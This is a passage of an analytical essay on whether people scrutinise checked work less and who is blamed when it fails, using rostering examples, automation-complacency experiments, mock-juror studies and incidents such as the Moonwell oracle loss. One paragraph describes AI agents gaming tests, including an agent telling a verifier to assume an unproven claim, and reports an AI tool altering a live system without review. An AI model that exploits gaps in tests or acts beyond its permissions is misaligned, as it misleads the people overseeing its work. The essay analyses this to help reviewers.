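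The professionals in these studies were mostly radiologists and airport screeners, who look for things they have learned to recognise. A signer may also have to notice that a specification is missing a rule. The visual experiments don't measure that ability, so they can't show whether a pass weakens it. They apply best to faults that a signer can see in a finished output, such as the two new nurses on one ward, and least to gaps in a theorem statement or a program's contract.

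### Telling the explanations apart

The roster experiment proposed earlier would show whether a pass makes ward managers miss more faults. To find out why, researchers would also have to vary the managers' workload and the share of dangerous rosters independently. Some managers would only review rosters, while others would also answer calls. Within each group, some would see a dangerous roster one time in five and others one time in fifty. In every combination, half the managers would see that the roster had passed, and half would know that a colleague would run the check later.

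The explanations make different predictions about the gap between those two halves:

| Explanation | With no competing work | What should remove or shrink the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Other work competes for attention | Little or no gap | Taking the other work away |
| Faults become rare | A gap, if the pass makes managers expect fewer faults | Giving both halves the same, believable fault rate |
| Someone else has already looked | A gap | Making it clear that nobody else has looked for this kind of fault |
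| Looking without seeing | A gap, even among managers who looked at the relevant entries | Nothing that only makes people look longer |

Researchers could then use the signal-detection formulas to interpret the gap. If managers who see a pass refuse fewer bad rosters and query fewer good ones, they have probably raised their criterion. If they refuse fewer bad rosters but query as many good ones, their sensitivity has fallen, which suggests they are taking in less of what they read.

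Such an experiment would take a lot of time. If one roster in fifty is dangerous, a manager has to review 500 rosters to see ten dangerous ones, which takes more than eight hours at a minute each. Each session would have to be long enough for complacency to appear, which took about 20 minutes in the flight simulator. The managers would also have to work equally long in every condition so that tiredness didn't distort the comparison.

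A study would also need to separate the true fault rate from the rate that managers expect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how to control both, though it tested a Claude model instead of people. The model reviewed financial briefs that another AI had drafted. The experimenter set the error rate and told the reviewer what it was. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing only if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it checked more as errors became more common, but it didn't follow the 4.5% rule. A similar study could tell ward managers the fault rate in their rosters and give some of them a false rate. If their checking followed the rate they were told rather than the true one, expectation would explain how much they checked.

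## When is it reasonable to look less closely?

It may be sensible for a signer to look less closely at work that has passed a check. A roster that has passed is less likely to contain a fault than one that hasn't, and a ward manager who spends ten minutes reviewing it can't spend those minutes with patients. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on what the manager would have found in those ten minutes.

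### The case for looking less

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki made the best-known defence of reduced monitoring. Nobody can watch every display at once, so even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some faults. A missed fault therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and then show that the person looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as adding that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

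An experiment in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) gives this defence some support. In a half-hour flight simulation with 48 malfunctions, 65 engineering students steered, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges. One group had no alarm. Each of the other four groups had an alarm that missed a fixed share of the malfunctions but never raised a false alarm.

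| Malfunctions the alarm caught | Found by student and alarm together | Share of the alarm's misses that students found |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73.2% | – |
| 68.75% | 90.7% | about 70% |
| 75% | 92.5% | about 70% |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | about 46% |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | about 33% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that students dealt with every malfunction the alarm caught. The figures at the bottom are rough because the best alarm missed only three malfunctions per student.

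With the best alarm, fewer than one malfunction in twenty got through, compared with more than one in four without any alarm. Students with the best alarm found only a third of what it missed, which looks like complacency, but they underestimated its reliability, putting it at 87% when it was really 94%. Eye tracking showed that students with the two most reliable alarms spent the least time on the gauges. Students with the least reliable alarm ended up watching the gauges as much as those who had none. They kept up their detection rate by taking attention from steering, which got worse over the session.

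However, the ideal amount of monitoring doesn't always fall as a machine improves. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the most efficient way to divide attention in a similar flight simulation, and finds that it doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. By that standard, people in an earlier experiment who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. They also became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

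Moray and Inagaki are right that a missed fault proves little without a standard to compare it with. But a standard that counts all faults equally will mislead someone signing off on checked work. In the simulator, an engine malfunction was equally serious whether or not the alarm caught it, whereas the errors that remain after a formal check may be worse than the rule violations it removes.

### A thousand plans

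Suppose a solver produces 1,000 plans. Of these, 100 break a rule and another 20 meet every rule but have a residual error. A signer working without a check finds 60% of each kind. The organisation then installs a sound check, and the signer relaxes and finds only 30% of the residual errors.

| | Rule violations missed (of 100) | Residual errors missed (of 20) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, signer finds 60% | 40 | 8 | 48 |
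| Sound check, signer finds 30% | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Sound check, signer still finds 60% | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Total misses fall from 48 to 14, so the check is a success by that count, but the signer now misses 14 of the errors the check doesn't catch, up from 8.

Whether the checked process is better depends on how bad a residual error is. If missing one is *k* times as bad as missing a rule violation, the loss is 40 + 8*k* without the check and 14*k* with it. The checked process is therefore worse when *k* is above 40/6, or about 6.7.

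The same steps work for any numbers. Let there be *V* rule violations and *R* residual errors. The signer finds a share *a* of both kinds without the check, and a smaller share *b* of the residual errors with it. The checked process is worse when

*k* > (1 − *a*)*V* / ((*a* − *b*)*R*).

The top of the fraction is the number of rule violations that used to get through, and the bottom is the number of extra residual errors that get through now. If the signer doesn't relax at all, the bottom is zero and the check can't do harm.

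The formula implies that a check can make the process worse when the solver is good. Suppose the solver improves until only ten plans in the thousand break a rule, while residual errors stay at 20. Without the check, the signer misses 4 rule violations and 8 residual errors, or 12 in total. With it, a relaxed signer misses 14 residual errors, so the checked process is worse even if both kinds of error do equal harm. The better solver leaves fewer violations for the check to catch, but the signer's relaxation still adds six missed residual errors, as many as before.

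Nobody can work out *k* from the check itself, so someone who knows the work has to estimate it before anyone can decide how much less closely to read work that has passed. A nurse who gets ten minutes too little rest breaks a rule but probably harms no one, while leaving two new nurses alone on acute medicine could lead to a death. In other work, an error that remains after the check may only be a nuisance, such as a timetable that is legal but unpopular.

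### How much reading a plan deserves

A simple model shows what the right reduction would be. Suppose a signer spends *e* minutes on a plan, and the chance that an error survives the reading is exp(−*e*/τ). The constant τ measures how slow the reading is: every τ minutes cut the chance of survival to 37% of what it was. If τ is five minutes, finding 60% of errors takes about 4.6 minutes. Let *q* be the chance that a plan contains an error, *L* the cost of missing one and *c* the cost of a minute's reading. The signer should choose *e* to minimise

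*qL*·exp(−*e*/τ) + *ce*.

One more minute lowers the expected loss at a rate of (*qL*/τ)·exp(−*e*/τ), so the signer should stop when that rate has fallen to *c*. This gives the best effort:

*e*⋆ = τ ln(*qL*/*c*τ), or zero when *qL* is at most *c*τ.

In the second case, even the first minute of review isn't worthwhile. In the first case, the best reader misses a share *c*τ/*qL* of the errors. Multiplying that by *q* gives *c*τ/*L* missed errors per plan, which doesn't depend on *q*. When errors become rarer, a rational signer therefore finds a smaller share of them, so a falling detection rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness.

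In the example, the share of plans with an error falls from 12% (120 of 1,000) to 2.2% (20 of the 900 that pass). If finding 60% of errors was the right level of effort before the check, and all errors cost the same, then *c*τ must equal 0.4 × 0.12 × *L*, or 0.048*L*. After a pass, *qL* is only 0.022*L*, which is less than *c*τ, so the signer should approve every passed plan unread. All 20 remaining errors would get through, but that is still fewer than the 48 the signer would miss by finding 60% of the original 120.

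This is the most extreme form of the defence of reduced scrutiny, and it fails because it counts the two kinds of error together. The error rate falls from 12% to 2.2% only because the check removes rule violations. The share of plans with residual errors rises slightly, from 2.0% (20 of 1,000) to 2.2% (20 of 900), because the check removes 100 plans but none of those errors.

The signer's best response then depends on whether one reading finds both kinds of fault. On a roster it often doesn't, since recounting rest hours and thinking about who will be working with whom are separate jobs. The signer can drop the recounting. Under the rule, the signer should do slightly more of the other job than before, enough to find 64% of the residual errors instead of 60%. If each job used to take 4.6 minutes, the total falls from 9.2 minutes to 5.1, a saving of 44%.

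In other work, a single reading finds both kinds of error. A reviewer going through a program line by line may notice both an overflow and a misread request. The check has removed part of the reason for that reading, so it is right to read somewhat less closely, and *k* determines how much less. Each row of the table assumes that finding 60% was the right level before the check.

| *k* | Share of residual errors worth finding after a pass | Residual errors missed (of 20) | Change in reading time per plan |
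|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20 | no reading at all |
| 5 | 28% | 14.4 | 64% less |
| 10 | 46% | 10.8 | 33% less |
| 20 | 55% | 9 | 13% less |
| 45 | 60% | 8 | none |

The drop to 30% in the example would be about right if a residual error were five times as bad as a rule violation, but much too large if it were twenty times as bad. If it were more than 45 times as bad, the signer should spend longer on each plan than before.

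The threshold of 6.7 also leaves out the value of the signer's time. If finding 60% was the right level, that time must be very valuable, and counting the time saved raises the threshold above 50 when one reading finds both kinds. This strengthens the case for looking less closely. But the hospital gains the time while patients bear the extra errors, so they might not agree that one should be weighed against the other.

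People are poor at following rules like this without help. *Failure of Intuition* tested when people change strategy in target detection, throwing and memory tasks. No participant switched at the right point, and most didn't adjust when the task became harder. Every participant switched at an optimal point in a version that removed all uncertainty about their own ability. So they could apply the rule, but seem not to have known how good they were at the tasks. A signer has the same difficulty with τ, because nobody tells them which errors a reading missed.

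Signers also have to guess *q*, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If 2.2% of passed rosters have a residual error, there is about an even chance that thirty in a row will have none. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss on a British railway in which a team relied on a much shorter record. The team had walked back from a work site without incident while trains were running, and assumed that doing so again after lunch would be no problem.

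### A break-even point from the prescribing experiment

The thousand plans are invented, but the prescribing experiment supplies measured rates for a similar calculation. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the equation it needs. They split a person's failures according to whether the machine succeeded or failed on the same case:

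P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine succeeds)·*s* + P(person fails | machine fails)·(1 − *s*),

where *s* is the share of faults that the machine catches. As Lyell and colleagues found, students missed 8.3% of the dangers with correct alerts, 77.8% when the system missed them too, and 49.1% with no alerts. An alert system therefore lowers total omissions if

8.3*s* + 77.8(1 − *s*) < 49.1,

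which means that *s* has to be above 28.7/69.5, or about 41%. A system that missed more than half of the dangerous prescriptions could still leave students missing fewer overall.

That figure assumes that students would behave the same way however reliable the system was, and the flight simulation suggests they wouldn't. People might find almost none of the faults that a very reliable system missed. But even if they found none, the break-even point would rise only to about 56%, and most systems that anyone would buy should easily exceed that.

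With a system that catches 90% of the dangerous medicines, students would miss about 15% in total, down from 49%. This average hides the same problem as before, because half of the misses would come from the one-tenth of cases in which the system had failed. If a dangerous medicine that the system misses does more than about 13 times as much harm as one that it catches, students would do less total harm without the system.

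For a sound check, *s* is the share of all faults that break a rule. With the rates from the thousand plans, the check lowers the total only if the rules cover more than 43% of the faults. They cover 83% in the original example but only 33% after the solver improves, so the check then raises the total.

Other experiments found a different break-even point. Onnasch and colleagues report that in Wickens and Dixon's 2007 meta-analysis of 22 studies, people did worse with an automated aid than with none when its reliability fell below about 70% (95% confidence interval 65% to 75%). Many of those aids also raised false alarms, which are not included in the 41% figure and which lead people to disregard warnings. In the flight simulation, which had no false alarms, an alarm with reliability just below that threshold still raised detection from 73% to 91%.

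Gadala and colleagues argue that a tool's usefulness depends on how it affects the person's final decision. In their spell-checker experiment, that effect varied with the person's ability and the difficulty of the task. A smoke detector that picks up the faintest smoke may lead to deaths if people get so used to false alarms that they stay in bed. An organisation can't rely on a break-even point found with students writing prescriptions. It has to measure how well its own signers handle faults that the machine catches and faults that it misses, both with and without the machine.

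### When a pass is evidence about the remaining errors

Passing a check should sometimes reassure the signer about the errors that remain, though it hasn't in the cases so far. Suppose a tired deputy draws up a roster by hand. Tiredness makes the deputy more likely both to get the rest hours wrong and to put the two new nurses on the same shift. If the rest hours pass the check, the deputy was probably paying attention, so the other parts of the roster are probably better too.

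This works only if the two kinds of fault tend to occur together. Let *p* be the share of all plans with a fault that the rules don't mention, and *v* the share that break a rule. Among the plans that pass, the share with an unmentioned fault is

*p* − cov/(1 − *v*),

where cov is the covariance between the two kinds of fault: the share of plans that have both, minus *pv*. With positive covariance a pass is good news, with zero covariance it is no news, and with negative covariance it is slightly bad news.

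In the thousand plans, the rate of faults outside the rules rose from 2.0% to 2.2% after the check because none of the 20 plans with such a fault also broke a rule. If the two kinds of fault were independent, the check would reject two of the 20, leaving 18 in 900, which is still 2.0%. If 12 of the 20 also broke a rule, only eight would be left among the 900, and the rate would fall to 0.9%. The signer would then have a good reason to look less closely even for faults outside the rules.

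Common causes of both kinds of fault include a misread request, an out-of-date staff list and a careless author. A signer can judge whether such a cause is likely from knowing how the work was produced, but not from the pass alone.

Combining two checks raises a similar problem. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled an expert who must decide whether a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. The expert has two arguments, failure-free tests and a proof that the system meets its specification. In one plausible case, adding the proof cut the expert's doubt to a third of what it was with the tests alone.

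Littlewood and Wright expect the doubts left by two arguments for the same claim, such as testing and a proof, to be linked. If each argument leaves 10% doubt, the two together may therefore leave more than the 1% that would remain if they were independent. The tests depend on an oracle, the standard used to judge whether each result is correct, and the proof depends on the specification. Someone who misunderstood the task may have got both wrong in the same way. In some versions of their model, an entirely successful second argument lowered the expert's confidence in the claim. They take no position on whether this happens with real experts and real systems, but the result means we can't assume that passing another check never lowers confidence.

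The sign can also reverse when the solver uses the check to improve its output. If a solver revises each plan until it passes, its careless plans pass too, so a pass is no longer evidence of careful work. The revisions can also introduce errors. Suppose an experienced nurse on acute medicine has had only nine hours' rest. The solver replaces her with a rested nurse who qualified three months ago, and the roster passes. If the solver repairs all 100 rule-breaking plans this way and 30 of the repairs create a dangerous combination, 50 of the 1,000 plans now have a residual error, which is 5.0% overall but 30% among the repaired plans.

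An AI system that has learned to get passes may find ways to pass without doing the work, as the agent in the security project did when it told the verifier to assume what it couldn't prove. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 attempts at hard programming tasks. In 50 of them it writes code that exploits a gap in the tests, and all 50 pass. The other 950 are honest attempts, of which 20%, or 190, pass. Exploits then account for 50 of the 240 passes, or 21%. A reviewer should therefore put the chance that an attempt is an exploit at 5% before seeing the result and 21% after seeing that it passed.

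The effect almost vanishes on easy tasks. If 95% of honest attempts pass, only 5.2% of passes are exploits. A reviewer should therefore read more closely when a task that honest attempts usually fail gets a pass, though a busy team will be most pleased to see that result. The ward manager is in a similar position on a night when few rested nurses are available. She sees the same message, that the roster satisfies every constraint, whether it passed at the first attempt or only after forty revisions.

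## Who gets the blame when a checked answer turns out to be wrong?

Suppose a patient on acute medicine dies on the night the two new nurses are alone there. Investigators would find that the roster met every rule the solver was given, that the check worked, and that the ward manager signed the roster. They could blame the manager, the hospital that left experience out of its rules, or the company that sold the solver. How people divide the blame depends on who is judging, what they know about the cause, and whether a machine gave a different answer from the person who signed.

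### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when the system fails, an operator who had little control over it takes the blame, and the machine's reputation stays intact.

One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve opened and then jammed, so cooling water drained out, and the backup supply couldn't replace it because somebody had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed the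 position of those valves, and the operators had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water, and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission on the accident described systemic problems at the plant, but also concluded that the incident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects to explanations that stop there. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had built a control room that gave the operators wrong information.

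In the other case, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot needs those sensors, so control passed to the pilots, who also lost the protection that normally keeps them from stalling the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, the opposite of what a stall requires. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its own reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators listed the crew's responses, their training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, and one report did not mention until its second half that Airbus had already begun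 to replace these sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Flight 447 is close to a case in which work passed a formal check and then failed. Under the certification standards that Elish cites, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covered whether a startled crew could use that time well, although decades of research suggested that people handle such emergencies badly. The specification also had no rule for how the pilot and autopilot work together. Because the autopilot had not malfunctioned by its own standard, the failure could be attributed only to the pilots.

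Two accidents chosen to illustrate an idea can't show how often this happens. How little control these people had is also debatable. Elish acknowledges that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover from the stall, so some of the blame may have been fair. Elish studies how the press and public assign blame, particularly in America, rather than who is legally liable. She suggests that news coverage and official reports may carry those attitudes into the law, but the two cases don't demonstrate it. American aviation law doesn't need those attitudes to hold pilots responsible, because a federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it.

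Elish also describes a case in which the machine was blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a particular wrong series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error as if it hadn't, so the technician gave the dose again. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake". By the time the story became public, nearly two years later, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could have noticed the problem only from patients' reports of pain. The Therac-25 had also failed to work as its designers intended, whereas the automation at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 largely had.

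People can blame a formal check if a soundness bug lets a false proof through, because the check is then broken, as the Therac-25 was. But if the specification is missing a rule, the check has worked correctly, and investigators looking for a malfunction will be left with only the signer to blame. Elish's argument therefore implies that a signer is more likely to be blamed when the check is sound than when it is faulty.

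### Outages and a mispriced token

AI coding tools have produced several recent failures, but none fits the pattern as well as Flight 447. Amazon's cloud division had an outage in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let an AI tool make changes without oversight. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the outage affected one service in one region.

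Amazon blamed its staff rather than a tool it makes, much as Elish would predict. It may still be right, because an access role that is too broad would let a person or an ordinary script do the same damage. However, the work that failed had not been checked. The Decoder reports that the tools had an operator's permissions and nobody had to review their changes. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only afterwards.

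A second dispute concerned outages on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026. Fortune (2026), again drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting. Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but also faulted its own systems for letting the error spread. Neither account mentions a check that the engineer's work had passed.

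Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, is a better example of work that passed its checks. Its users borrow against tokens they deposit, and if a deposit loses too much value, anyone can repay part of the loan and take the tokens. A program called an oracle supplies the prices. One of the tokens, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 ether, or about $2,200. On 15 February 2026 Moonwell began using a new oracle that failed to multiply the 1.12 by ether's dollar price, so it priced cbETH at $1.12. Automated traders immediately began repaying small debts and seizing the tokens behind them. They took 1,096 cbETH and left Moonwell with $1.78 million of debt that nobody would repay.

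The change had been through several reviews. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an account by an anonymous author, reports that GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers then approved the change, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell's governing community favoured it. The code tested whether each price was greater than zero, and $1.12 passed. No test checked whether a price was plausible, so the specification was missing a rule. The formal approval process also slowed the repair, because correcting the oracle required a five-day vote and waiting period.

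Most of the early blame went to an AI. The record of the change credited Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* called the oracle "vibe-coded", a term for software that people get an AI to write without examining it closely. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also attributes the faulty code to Claude as co-author. The evidence for this is weaker than the headlines suggest, because Rekt's list of Claude's contributions consists of small repairs and safeguards, including the test for positive prices, but not the pricing formula. The auditor who first publicised Claude's part also pointed out that a person reviews an AI's code and decides what to do with it. Others blamed Moonwell, which had suffered two other oracle failures in the previous four months or so.

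Nobody seems to have blamed a particular reviewer, perhaps because so many people had approved the change. Amazon, which makes its own AI tools, blamed users for its failures. Outsiders with no stake in Claude were quick to blame it for what went wrong at Moonwell. In real cases like these, the people assigning blame often have interests of their own, and the facts are disputed. Experiments avoid both problems by giving randomly chosen people the same story with one detail changed.

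### What mock jurors make of a machine that missed the fault too

The closest test comes from Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere. In 2025 they asked 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist. For 652 of them, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and for the other 682, a cancer. The jurors had to decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care owed to the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who decided against the radiologist in each version of the story:

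| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who missed something the AI found were blamed more often than those who had no AI. In the brain-bleed case, the rise from 56.3% to 72.9% was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). If the five groups were about equal in size, the rise in the cancer case was also significant (*p* about 0.01).

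The second row matters most to a signer, because there the AI reported nothing wrong and the radiologist agreed. Jurors were slightly more lenient than when there was no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant in either case (*p* = 0.33 for the brain bleed). An all-clear could still be useful as a defence, because with about 130 jurors in each group, the brain-bleed result is compatible with anything from an 18-point fall in verdicts against the radiologist to a 6-point rise.

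In the brain-bleed case, verdicts against the radiologist fell from a half to about a third when jurors were told the AI's *false omission rate*, the share of its all-clears that are mistaken (the 1% in the third row). The changes in the cancer case went the same way but were small enough to be chance, on the same assumption about group sizes. Bernstein's team suspect that the two cases differed because jurors saw the illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

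In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that learning its error rates corrects this and makes them more sympathetic to the doctor. That explains well why jurors forgave a radiologist who overruled an AI with many false alarms. It is less convincing for the third row, because an AI whose all-clears are right 99% of the time sounds very reliable. Jurors may have concluded that it was reasonable to rely on it, or that a bleed it had missed must have been hard to see. An experiment could separate these explanations by raising the share of wrong all-clears to one in five. That would remind jurors more strongly that AI makes mistakes, but it would also make relying on the AI much harder to excuse.

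The AI in these stories was looking for the thing the radiologist missed, but the roster check has no rule about experience. Jurors who understood this difference might be harsher on the ward manager, whose job was to judge what the rules omit. Others might treat the pass as a second opinion in the manager's favour. To get the benefit seen in the third row, the manager would need to know how often passed rosters turn out to be dangerous, and proof that the check is sound doesn't provide that figure.

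Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after receiving the AI's result. Nearly 75% of jurors decided against the radiologist who had looked once, and 53% against the one who had looked twice.

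The second radiologist had missed the bleed twice and still got more sympathy. The experiment wasn't designed to explain why, but jurors may have seen an independent first reading as a sign of care. A signer might likewise be judged less harshly for reviewing a roster before seeing whether it had passed, and for keeping a record of that review. But the AI raised an alarm in both versions, so the experiment covers only people who overrule a warning, not people who miss a problem that the AI also missed.

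### Doctors who take the machine's advice

Bernstein's jurors punished disagreement with an AI that turned out to be right. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a doctor follows an AI's advice and the patient is harmed anyway. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and her doctor either followed the recommendation or gave her the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

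The participants included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting got similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues tested this similarity formally, but the test could rule out only medium or larger differences, so a small one could remain.

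However, accepting or rejecting the advice changes both whether the doctor agrees with the AI and which dose the patient receives. Rearranging the average ratings by dose separates the two.

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | American adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
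| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Each group rated the doctor the AI had backed higher for both doses. Among Americans, the gap was 0.42 points for each dose and statistically significant. Among the German doctors, it was clear only for the nonstandard dose, and among the other Germans, only for the standard one.

This result is compatible with Bernstein's finding that an AI's agreement gave the radiologist no significant protection, because every doctor in the chemotherapy experiment had advice from an AI, so the experiment compares agreement with disagreement. Bernstein's results show the same gap, with 50.0% of jurors against the radiologist when the AI agreed and 72.9% when it disagreed. Comparison with a third group, in which the radiologist had no AI, suggests that most of the gap comes from a penalty for disagreeing with the AI rather than a reward for agreeing.

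If that is right, a signer who approves passed work that turns out to be wrong is in roughly the same position as someone who had no check. The penalty would fall on signers who approve work that failed a check or who overrule a warning. These experiments don't cover signers who refuse a passed roster that was fine. Nobody sues over a roster the hospital never used, but the manager may still have to explain the delay to colleagues.

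### Human and machine as partners

A jury judges one defendant, but people in an organisation more often have to divide the blame between a person and the system that person worked with. Experiments on this appear to contradict one another.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. The stories used in the experiments described a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loan applications, either by discriminating against applicants or by falsifying their finances or misfiling their papers. The team consisted of one human and a partner, which was an AI system for half of the participants and a second human for the other half. The story never revealed which member had caused the mistake. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two, from 0 (all on the partner)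 to 100 (all on the first human).

Participants assigned that human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the partner was an AI. In the three comparisons where participants imagined being that person, they assigned themselves 41, 48 and 45 points with a human partner, and 48, 59 and 56 with an AI. Their share of the blame therefore rose from below half to above half in two of the three comparisons. The severity of the harm made no detectable difference.

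Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to autonomy, because participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague would. In the experiment that measured this, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. Nyilasy's team had not registered their plans in advance, which left them more freedom in the analysis. The slider also ran only between the human and the AI, so participants who thought the bank or the AI's developer was responsible had no way to record it. They might have moved the slider towards the human simply because an AI can't answer for anything.

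Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people can blame an AI more than its user. In their story, money disappears after an AI hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated the blame of the AI and the user separately, from 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, the AI received 74 and the user 50. When the user had told the AI to hack them, the AI received 47 and the user 87.

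The main difference from the loan experiments is that participants in the hacking story were told the cause, and they blamed whoever had chosen the harmful method. In the loan experiments, nobody could tell who had made the mistake, and people fell back on the idea that a human is in charge. Even in the hacking story, Carro and Lagnado found a tendency to hold humans to account. When they swapped the roles, so that a human made the decision in one version and an AI made the same decision in another, participants judged the human to be more of a cause.

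The two results suggest how people might assign blame for the night roster. If the inquiry finds that the solver paired the two new nurses, people may blame the solver, since it chose the method. If they know only that "the team" of manager and solver produced a bad roster, they will probably lean towards blaming the manager. However, neither experiment included a person whose only role was to approve the result, and people may also blame such a person for signing.

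Earlier experiments are similarly divided. In 2020 Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung found that when a text conversation went badly, people shifted some of the responsibility from the other person to an AI that had suggested replies. They called the AI a moral crumple zone, reversing the roles in Elish's account. Even experiments on shared driving disagree. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Awad and colleagues found people blamed the automated driver less when both it and a human had erred, while Franklin and colleagues found people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested.

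### When the machine can't be at fault

People can assign blame to an AI in a questionnaire, but the AI can't pay compensation. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people redistribute that blame when they can no longer assign it to the AI. Each of 199 American mock jurors read two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as the loss of business data. The jurors first divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company that had deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the points again among the other three.

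Among the participants who had answered enough questions about the stories correctly, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Three of them happened to give identical first answers for the same story, which makes their second answers easy to compare:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
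| Second answer, juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

When the AI was removed from the division of blame, Juror A moved all 15 of its points to the company. Juror B split them among the company, the victim and the user in proportion to their existing shares, so the victim and the user together gained eight points. Juror C gave the victim and the user 25 more points and lowered the company's share.

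How often blame "leaks" from the AI to the victim or the user depends on how the AI's share should be reassigned. If the company should take on all of it, jurors B and C both let some blame leak, and this happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If it is fair to scale up everyone else's share in proportion, only juror C let blame leak, and this happened in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The second figure is safer because the first assumes that the company should answer for everything the AI does, which is a question about liability rules rather than about jurors.

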